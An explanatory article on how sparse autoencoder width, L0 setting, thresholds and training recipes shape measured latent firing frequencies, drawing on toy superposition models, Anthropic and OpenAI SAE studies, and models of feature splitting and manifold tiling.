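# How measured feature sparsity depends on the size and sparsity setting of a sparse autoencoder

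## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and why feature frequency matters

Feature sparsity is how rarely a neural network's internal variables, called features, are active. According to the theory of superposition, a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. To measure feature sparsity in a language model, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few components at a time. Researchers choose how many components the SAE has and roughly how many can be active at once, and both choices affect the sparsity they measure.

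### Activations, features and concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. Individual entries in this vector are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation vector had 512 entries (neurons), one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

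Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed patterns of weights across all the entries. In the simplest theory, each feature has one direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) similarly found that an image network's vector for an elephant plus its vector for a pink ball came close to its vector for a picture of both. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to this theory, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat linear directions as a useful approximation for some settings.

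A *feature* is a variable that the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A *concept* is a property of text that people can name and count, such as "is in Arabic script". A model might have one feature for that concept, several, or none. A *latent* is one component of an SAE, and it may or may not match a feature or a concept. Papers use these words differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature by its connection to a concept, Bricken and colleagues call their latents "features", and Klindt and colleagues list half a dozen other names for the underlying variables. The distinction matters when measuring frequency. We can count how often a concept occurs in a corpus and how often an SAE's latent fires, but we can't count how often a feature occurs directly because nobody has a list of the model's features.

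### The toy models of 2022

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a readout along any direction that overlaps with its own picks up some of it.

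A network can store two nonnegative features, x₁ and x₂, in a single dimension with little error if they are rarely active together. Suppose it stores h = x₁ − x₂, then reads x₁ back as the positive part of h and x₂ as the positive part of −h. The readout is exact when at most one feature is active, but wrong when both are, because they partly cancel. If each is independently active on one token in a hundred, both are active on one token in ten thousand. Setting negative values to zero is essential. As the features become rarer, a decoder that does this recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder misses at least half, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

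The first clear demonstration that training produces such arrangements seems to be that of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their inputs were lists x of n invented features. Feature i was zero with probability Sᵢ and otherwise took a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a choice of distribution that Elhage and colleagues call arbitrary. Its frequency was therefore 1 − Sᵢ. The network had to squeeze the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and recover them:

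h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimised the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

in which Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i, a plain multiplier on the squared error for that feature.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all five were always active, the two most important features got a dimension each and the other three got no direction. When each feature was active a fifth of the time, the four most important shared the two dimensions as opposite pairs, and the least important still had no direction. When each was active a tenth of the time, all five had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

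To see how frequency and importance interact, Elhage and colleagues then gave a model two features to represent in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the frequency of both from 1 down to 0.01. Depending on importance and frequency, the second feature ended up without a direction, with the dimension to itself, or in superposition with the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

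Another of their experiments suggests how sharp such a threshold can be. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the pentagon at first only stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it no longer had a direction. If language models have similar thresholds, an estimate of frequency that is off by a factor of three could make a correct theory yield a false prediction.

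These were tiny networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated some of the experiments with other activation functions and got quite different borders. Two numbers per feature are also too few when features occur together. When two features were often active, and always at the same time, the network kept one combined direction and lost the difference between them. Four years on, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons.

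### What a test on a language model needs

If the toy models are right, the most important properties of a real model are how frequent and how important its features are, as Elhage and colleagues noted. They listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate the frequency and importance curves. In a toy experiment the researcher sets both before training, but in a language model both are unknown.

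A feature's frequency predicts little about how a model represents it unless we also know the feature's importance. A model may have no direction for a common feature that hardly improves its predictions, but a whole dimension for a rare feature that improves them a lot. A researcher who knows only the frequencies can therefore reconcile the theory with almost any finding. Importance is hard to estimate because a language model's loss has no separate weight for each feature. The nearest equivalent is how much an accurate value for the feature improves next-token prediction.

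Feature frequency also affects how much superposition to expect. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If n features are each active with probability p, the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of n · p · log(1/p). For a fixed number of dimensions, reducing p from one token in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the maximum n almost sevenfold. Real feature frequencies probably span a far wider range. Language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably occur in fewer than one token in a million.

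That last figure, though, is how often a concept appears in text, while the theory depends on how often the model's own variable is active. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues point out, so researchers have to estimate them before they can say how often each is active.

### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, W packs a long and mostly empty list x into a short vector h. Researchers train an SAE to do the reverse, given only a large collection of activation vectors h. Even with W known, this would be a problem with more unknowns than equations and no unique answer. What makes it feasible is the assumption that few entries of x are non-zero at a time. An SAE has two parts:

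f = σ(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + b

The encoder is the matrix E with offsets c, followed by an activation function σ, and it computes a value fᵢ of zero or more for each latent. The decoder adds up the columns of D, one direction per latent, each weighted by its fᵢ, plus a constant b. Those columns are the dictionary. In its general form, the training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. S(f) measures how active the latents are (it has nothing to do with the probability Sᵢ above), and λ sets how heavily that activity counts.

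The *width* of an SAE is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on their 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reached 16 million on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero. *L0* is the average number of latents active per token, and a latent's *firing frequency* is the share of tokens on which it is active. Some latents go dead, meaning they stop firing entirely. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90% of latents in Gao and colleagues' tests, so many training recipes add a loss term to revive them.

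At a given width, a sparse autoencoder with a lower L0 normally reconstructs its input less accurately. The main designs differ in how the researcher sets this tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy.

The **L1** penalty, the oldest of the four, penalises the sum of the latents' values. It replaces a penalty on the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't reduce directly because that number changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researcher chooses λ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. Because the penalty increases with the size of the values, it makes them too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Training must also hold the dictionary directions at length one. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions, without making any latent inactive.

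**TopK**, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest latents on every token and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty. L0 is therefore k, and a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot.

**BatchTopK** fixes only the average number of active latents per token, at k. It pools a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest latent activations (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, because otherwise a token's active latents would depend on which other tokens were processed with it.

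The **JumpReLU** autoencoder in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. That number has no usable gradient on a single token, but its average over many tokens does, and the method estimates that gradient. Each threshold settles where the reconstruction error saved by the weakest surviving activations equals λ. The researcher sets λ rather than L0, and so has to search for the λ that gives the desired L0. To target L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

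### The model or the dictionary

If an SAE worked perfectly, its dictionary would consist of the model's own feature directions, its latents would take the values of the features, and each latent would fire with the frequency 1 − Sᵢ used in superposition theory.

The loss does not guarantee this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the feature is absent. With a plain ReLU, the latent also fires on some tokens where the feature is absent. A well-placed threshold removes these false positives, which lowers the measured frequency even though the model and the direction are the same.

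Width also affects how often latents fire, so even an SAE that reconstructs activations well can give a wrong picture of how common the model's features are. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space densely with directions. It would reveal no structure, and its latents would almost never fire, however common the model's features were. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but wider ones do replace general latents with more specific ones (feature splitting), and a general latent can stop firing on cases that a specific one covers (absorption). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the choice of width is subjective.

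Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, although finding similar latents in different models inclined them to think that features exist beyond any one model. Every frequency measured with an SAE is open to the same doubt, since it may be a property of the dictionary rather than of the model.

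## What a latent's firing frequency measures, and what the settings fix in advance

"Feature frequency" can mean how often a concept occurs in text, how often the model's own variable is active, or how often an SAE latent fires. Superposition theory is about the model's variable, but researchers usually publish how often latents fire.

### Arabic script, counted three ways

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 latents, one of which responds mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script has its own blocks of characters in Unicode, so they could label Arabic tokens automatically. These made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired.

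These two figures put a ceiling on the latent's firing frequency without settling it. Call the concept's frequency c, the latent's firing frequency F, the share of Arabic tokens on which the latent fires r, and the share of its firings that fall on Arabic tokens q. The share of all tokens that are Arabic and also set off the latent is both c · r and F · q, so

F = c · r / q

With c at 0.13% and q at 81%, F is 0.16% if the latent fires on every Arabic token and 0.08% if it fires on half of them. If r were also 81%, F would be exactly 0.13%, the frequency of Arabic script, even though the latent would fail to fire on 19% of Arabic tokens and would fire on an equal number of other tokens. A match between two frequencies is therefore weak evidence that a latent tracks a concept.

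This latent misses some Arabic. In a random set of examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on those five instead. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent typically fires only on the second, and another latent fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues name three other latents that cover Arabic and related scripts alongside the main one. The same SAE has only one latent for DNA sequences.

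How often the model itself represents Arabic script is unknown, and the counts are compatible with two possibilities. If the model has one variable for the script, that variable's frequency is probably closer to the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents fires than to the main latent's frequency. If it has separate variables for the article and for the first half of a split character, each latent's frequency might be about right.

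The concept's frequency can't be used in place of the model's either. The DNA latent fires on the characters 5'- in front of a sequence, which are not DNA, and when Bricken and colleagues removed its contribution, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed. The latent may also not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, perhaps because the model can't yet tell what it is reading. A variable meaning "DNA comes next" has a different frequency from the concept "is DNA", and an SAE isn't wrong if its latent matches the variable. The concept's frequency also depends on how someone defines the concept. The test for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate latent. The test's correlation with the main base64 latent was only 0.38, against 0.74 for Arabic script.

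### Firing frequencies add up to L0

Whatever the latents stand for, their frequencies obey a simple accounting rule. Take a table with one row for each of N tokens and one column for each of M latents, and put a tick wherever a latent is active. Each row has L0 ticks on average, so the table holds N · L0. The column for latent i has N · Fᵢ ticks, where Fᵢ is its firing frequency. Both counts cover the same ticks, so

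F₁ + F₂ + … + F_M = L0

and the mean firing frequency is L0 / M, the L0 divided by the width.

In a TopK SAE, the researcher chooses both k and the width, so the mean firing frequency, which is k divided by the width, is known before the SAE processes any text. With k = 64, it is 0.39% at a width of 16,384 and 0.049% at a width of 131,072. This eightfold difference comes only from the division, so it would appear for any language model and any corpus, and for random vectors too, as long as the k largest values are positive. Gao and colleagues found that they almost always are.

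With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, the mean firing frequency depends on both the penalty and the activations. But if the researcher tunes the penalty to reach a target L0, that target fixes the mean.

The same rule holds for a model's true features, but there the individual firing frequencies determine the average number active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, assigns each feature its own firing probability, and those probabilities produce an average of 34 active features. In an SAE on a language model, the researcher first sets the average number of active latents, k, and training divides that total among the latents. A mean firing frequency of 0.049% would be a finding about the model only if the researcher had independent grounds for both k and the width.

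### What stays free is the shape

A mean firing frequency of 0.39% could come from 16,384 latents that each fire on 0.39% of tokens, or from 64 latents that fire on every token and 16,320 that never fire. Where a real SAE falls between these extremes depends on the activations, so the shape of the distribution can carry information about the model that the mean can't.

The total does limit how many latents can fire often. If L0 is 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than a tenth of tokens, because the frequencies of 500 such latents would add up to more than 50. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, lists as one of its training targets that fewer than 2% of latents fire that often. Its narrower SAEs have 32,768 latents and k = 50, so the limit of 500 is 1.5% of their latents, and they were bound to meet the target however training went.

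Researchers can also impose the shape of the frequency distribution. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats the active latents in a batch of B tokens as a budget of k · B matches between tokens and latents. TopK gives every token k matches. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE instead gives every latent a quota of tokens, so the researcher sets each latent's frequency in advance, either the same for all or falling along a chosen curve. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs fine-tuned with quotas along a curve preserved the language model's predictions better than TopK SAEs at the same L0. The curve was not arbitrary, since it came from frequencies in earlier SAEs, but it was still imposed. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a frequency distribution arose freely.

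Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried a gentler intervention. They noticed that the usual JumpReLU penalty, which counts active latents, depends only on the mean of the frequency distribution. The penalty is the same whether one latent fires on 20% of tokens or twenty fire on 1% each. So they added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, and trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The very frequent latents disappeared, the rest of the histogram hardly changed, and reconstruction at a given L0 became only slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was progress, because the new penalty may simply split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They also considered penalising the squared frequencies alone, which at a fixed mean minimises the variance and yields a histogram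 with few very rare or very common latents.

The way the reconstruction error enters the loss also affects how often latents fire. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes SAEs trained to reconstruct well with any number of active latents up to 128. Their firing frequencies skew lower than those of standard SAEs trained with k = 128.

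### Frequency histograms from real SAEs

Frequencies within one SAE span several orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. Most of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Many of their histograms had two peaks, which in one SAE lay near one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. Almost all latents around the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, but almost none were in the lower-frequency group, which they called the ultralow density cluster. In the SAE with the Arabic latent, 292 of the 4,096 latents fired on less than one token in a million.

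Bricken and colleagues concluded that the ultra-low-frequency cluster was an artefact of SAE training. More of these latents died with longer training, which suggests that many were still dying when training ended. But Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, summarised alongside their paper, found evidence that the cluster may reflect something in the model. More than half of Nanda's latents formed an ultra-low-frequency cluster, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, so that 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction appeared with a different random seed, which Nanda took as a hint that it was real. On either reading, these latents should not be counted as thousands of separate rare features, because they share one trigger even though each adds its own entry to the left end of the histogram.

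Not all SAEs show the second peak. In Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the logarithm of firing frequency roughly followed a bell curve with a single peak, which moved to lower frequencies as width grew at constant k. Ayonrinde instead fitted a Zipf law to the open SAEs from the same group, with a latent's frequency inversely proportional to its rank plus a constant. The fit was close overall (R² = 0.982) and closer still between ranks 100 and 20,000. Under a Zipf law, the number of latents keeps rising as frequency falls, until the dictionary runs out, whereas under a bell curve it declines again below the peak. The rarest latents fire less often than the Zipf law predicts. Ayonrinde interprets them as underused and adds a training loss to make them fire more often. This interpretation assumes that frequencies should follow the Zipf law, which a fit to existing SAEs can't establish.

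Under either curve, the mean firing frequency is a poor estimate of how often a typical latent fires. With the constant of 6.8 that Ayonrinde found for GPT-2 Small, a Zipf law at k = 64 and a width of 131,072 gives a mean of 0.049% but a median of about 0.010%, and only one latent in ten fires more often than the mean. Activation is also concentrated in the latents that fire most often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents each, and found that the ten most frequent latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

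*Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a better-known report of two peaks, is about latents' directions rather than how often they fire. Robert Huben compared six SAEs of widths from 256 to 8,192, all trained on the same layer of a small model with the same L1 coefficient. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, Huben took the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in a larger one. The scores clustered near 1, where the larger dictionary contained nearly the same direction, and near 0.3, which is about what random directions produce. More than 90% of the latents at width 256 had a close match, but fewer than a quarter at width 4,096 did. Bricken and colleagues suspected that their ultralow cluster partly explained the peak near 0.3, but nobody seems to have shown that the unmatched latents are the ones that rarely fire.

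Some evidence links firing frequency with reproducibility. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs twice on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M and paired the most similar latents. Pairs tended to have similar firing frequencies, and the more often both latents fired, the more similar their directions were. The paper found the same trend in other SAE designs. The frequencies of common latents therefore look fairly repeatable when the settings are held constant, but this comparison doesn't test what happens to them under different settings.

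### Latents that never fire

Dead latents, which never fire, are at the extreme left of the distribution. They count towards the width M in L0 / M but add nothing to L0, so the live latents' mean firing frequency is higher than L0 / M. Gao and colleagues tested remedies for dead latents on an SAE with about two million latents and k = 32, where the mean over all latents is one firing per 65,536 tokens. If 90% of the latents are dead, as happened without any remedy, the mean over live latents is ten times higher. In their largest SAE, which used the remedies, 7% were dead. A change in the training recipe can therefore change the mean firing frequency of live latents by a factor of about ten, even if the language model, the width and k stay the same.

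The definition of "dead" also varies. Gao and colleagues called a latent dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues found 168 latents that did not fire on any of 100 million examples. *Llama Scope* counts a latent as inactive if it does not fire in 100,000 tokens, and treats about 10% inactive as satisfactory, while acknowledging that this group includes very rare latents as well as training failures. A latent that fires once per million tokens would usually count as inactive in *Llama Scope*, but would fire about ten times in Gao and colleagues' window.

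Whether a latent ever fires also depends on the most extreme activations in the sample. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a latent's input into a constant shift and a signal that varies between samples. A latent whose shift is six standard deviations below zero fires only if the signal is more than six standard deviations above zero. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, where the signals were roughly normally distributed, the largest value along a random direction was 4.5 standard deviations, so such a latent would be dead. In a later layer with heavier tails, several samples exceeded six standard deviations, so a latent with the same shift would fire.

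### The threshold, the sample and the text

When every value above zero counts as a firing, weak and strong activations count equally toward a latent's frequency. Only 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was barely active were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those where its value exceeded 5. Counting only values above 5 would lower the latent's measured frequency and make its firings a much more reliable sign of Arabic script, without any change to the language model.

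Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case in GPT-2 Small. One latent is active on about 30% of tokens, but it takes a large value, typically between 14.6 and 14.8, only on the first token of a text. Nearly all of its activations are much weaker and have no evident meaning, and they guess that these are interference from the first-token direction. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up 1.6% of the total. The latent's measured frequency can therefore be about 30% or about 1.6%, depending on the activation cutoff.

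*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a common cutoff, such as BatchTopK's, makes some latents fire more often than they should and others less, because there is no reason for every latent to need the same cutoff. Reconstruction error is little help in choosing between selection rules. When *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* replaced the per-token selection of a trained TopK SAE with a constant threshold, set to keep the same average L0, the share of variance explained fell only from 0.858 to 0.851. Individual firing frequencies can still change even though their sum, the average L0, stays the same, because a latent's activity depends on how strongly other latents respond to the same token under the per-token rule but not under a constant threshold.

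Measuring how often a rare latent fires also takes a large sample. If firings were independent, the relative standard error of a measured frequency would be about one divided by the square root of the number of firings. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%, which implies an error of about 8%. In a sample of 10,000, it would have fired about three times. A latent that is active on one token in a million would fire about 100 times in 100 million tokens, for an error of about 10%. In practice, that precision takes more tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same latents. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem in their sample of 100 million tokens by taking only ten from each text.

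The lowest frequencies in many histograms are poorly measured because they rest on very few firings. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens, in which a latent with a frequency of one in ten million would fire once or twice, if at all. They also point out that one in ten million is in some sense the minimum frequency their training allows, because training starts reviving any latent that hasn't fired for ten million tokens.

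Finally, a latent's firing frequency depends on the text used to measure it. The Arabic latent would fire on a large share of the tokens in an Arabic newspaper, instead of at most 0.16%. A TopK SAE would still have k latents firing per token, so the other latents would have to fire less often in total. Text length also matters. One of the most frequent latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs becomes more active the further a token is from the start, so its firing frequency of 40% applies to texts of 64 tokens. Firing frequencies are also often measured on different text from that used for training. For example, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) trained its own SAEs on one web corpus, OpenWebText, and measured their firing frequencies on another, C4.

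The training text separately affects which latents exist to be counted. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2's activations for 195,000 clinical questions and answers. They argue that SAEs trained on broad text use their limited number of latents for common, generic patterns. The medical SAEs used theirs for specifically medical patterns and explained up to 20% more of the variance. A medical feature that occurs in both kinds of text might therefore have its own latent, with a measurable frequency, in a medical SAE but not in a general one, even though the language model is the same.

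## How a larger dictionary lowers measured frequencies

At a fixed L0, widening an SAE must lower the mean firing frequency, because the mean is L0 divided by the number of latents. This doesn't determine which latents become rarer. As width grows, latents from the smaller dictionary split into narrower ones, and new latents appear for concepts that were too rare to have one before. Splitting makes a variable look rarer than it is, while a latent for a rare concept can reveal something real about the model. A histogram of firing frequencies can't be used to distinguish the two, because both add latents at the low-frequency end.

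### Splitting divides a frequency and leaves L0 alone

Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens, and a wider SAE replaces it with four latents that each fire on a different quarter of those tokens. Each new latent has a frequency of 0.25%. Exactly one of the four fires wherever the old latent did, so the group still fires on 1% of tokens and contributes 0.01 to L0. The frequency of each latent is a quarter of the original's, even though the language model hasn't changed.

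The new latents' frequencies add up to the old latent's only if the new latents never fire together. If each of the four fired on 40% of the old latent's tokens, each would have a frequency of 0.4%, and the group would contribute 0.016 to L0. If the old latent remained and the four new ones never fired together, the group of five would contribute 0.02. In either case, other latents in a TopK SAE would have to fire less.

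Training can therefore favour dropping a general latent once the SAE has specific ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves a stronger result for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty. If a latent for "labrador" fires only when a latent for "dog" does, the pair is unstable unless their directions coincide, because a small change to their values would lower the loss. Latents for separate breeds, which never fire together, are much easier to keep stable. The disappearance of a "dog" latent from a wider dictionary is therefore no evidence that the language model lacks a general variable for dogs.

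The best-documented case of splitting is base64. In the SAE with 512 latents that Bricken and colleagues trained, a single latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents together seem to fire on those same tokens. One fires more on letters and another more on digits. The third responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not notice at first. The SAE with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

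These distinctions seem to exist in the model as well as in the dictionary. The digit latent raises the probability of base64 tokens in general but raises that of digits much less, which makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two consecutive digits into one token. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator", while a narrower one from a wider SAE, for "the" in machine-learning text, promotes "dataset" and "classifier". One of the wider dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. "The" is among the most common words in English, but if those latents rarely fire together, each fires on average less than a hundredth as often as the word occurs.

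Adding the frequencies of the narrow latents doesn't always give the original latent's frequency. Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one width may both split and merge to form those at the next, so the refinement is more complicated than a tree. A narrow latent can have more than one parent, and in that case no single group of latents has frequencies that add up to the original's.

### Concept coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

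In the largest published test of how width affects coverage, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs with the same L1 coefficient on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 below 300. Many latents in the wider SAEs were dead, meaning that they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

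| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Mean firing frequency of live latents, at most | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 0.029% | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 0.011% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 0.0026% | 1 in 12 million |

Both effects of width appear in these dictionaries. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE becomes two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If no two of the eleven fire on the same token and together they cover the same tokens as the original, their average frequency is an eleventh of the original's. The two larger SAEs also have a group of earthquake latents nearby, with no counterpart there in the smallest SAE. These latents are rare additions that did not require any existing latent to become rarer.

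To find out which concepts have their own latents, Templeton and colleagues ran prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five latents with the largest values on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the most important part of the explanation was that specific concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would, though only just.

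By this test, the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet can list all of them when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. The dictionary therefore misses things that the model represents in some form. The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it jointly. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

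They then looked at how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), favouring single-word names with few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly lower than one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than one token in 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by each SAE's number of live latents and plotted the chance of having a latent against them, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By this relation, an SAE would need on the order of a billion live latents to have a dedicated latent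 for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain this. If the concept at rank r has frequency c/r, and a dictionary gives one latent to each of the M most common concepts, the rarest concept with a latent has frequency c/M. A dictionary with ten times as many live latents would then have latents for concepts ten times rarer. The lowest frequency covered would depend on the size of the dictionary and the statistics of the text, regardless of how the language model represents the concepts.

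The relation is only approximate. How often a name appears can differ from how often its latent fires. For example, the latents for countries also fire on text that describes a country without naming it, and a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the element. The number of live latents is also uncertain, because rare latents can be counted as dead. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a more than 40% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. And because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, we can't tell from the study whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it was rare in Sonnet's training text or because it was rare in the SAE's.

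### Why common features can take most of the latents

If the largest SAE learned one latent per concept in order of frequency, it is odd that it has eleven latents for San Francisco and none for some London boroughs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a model of how this could happen. They treat SAE training as the division of N latents among the language model's features. Feature i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss that remains when the feature is active and its latents do as well as they can. The total to minimise is

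p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where the nᵢ add up to N.

The loss splits into separate terms only if each latent represents a single feature and the features lie in orthogonal subspaces. Absorption violates the first condition, and superposition violates the second. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems but assume the conditions hold to make the calculation possible.

In the simplest version, every feature is discrete, meaning it is either absent or present with a value of 1. When the feature is present, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, where λ is the penalty for an active latent. Further latents don't help. The first latent for feature i therefore saves pᵢ(1 − λ) on average, so the best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features. This agrees with the Sonnet results. Every latent would then have the correct frequency, and the only error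 in measured sparsity would come from the missing rarer features.

Some features have several dimensions, so no single direction can represent them. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, for example. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that each latent covered an arc. With more latents, the arcs became shorter, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. They call this tiling, and they call a continuous set of values like the circle a feature manifold. An SAE might lower its loss more by tiling a common manifold more finely than by adding a latent for a rare feature.

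To see when this happens, they assume that the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. When β is small, each additional latent reduces the loss only slightly, but the reductions continue over many latents. Under the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever feature it was assigned to, so feature i gets a number of latents proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

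If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the ratio of discovered features to latents tends towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features.

A single manifold feature is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with β far below α and all the others discrete. A simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. If this feature were active on one token in a hundred and its latents divided those tokens equally, without overlap, each latent would fire on about one token in ten billion. A histogram of latent frequencies would then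 consist mostly of extremely rare latents, nearly all of them representing parts of one common feature.

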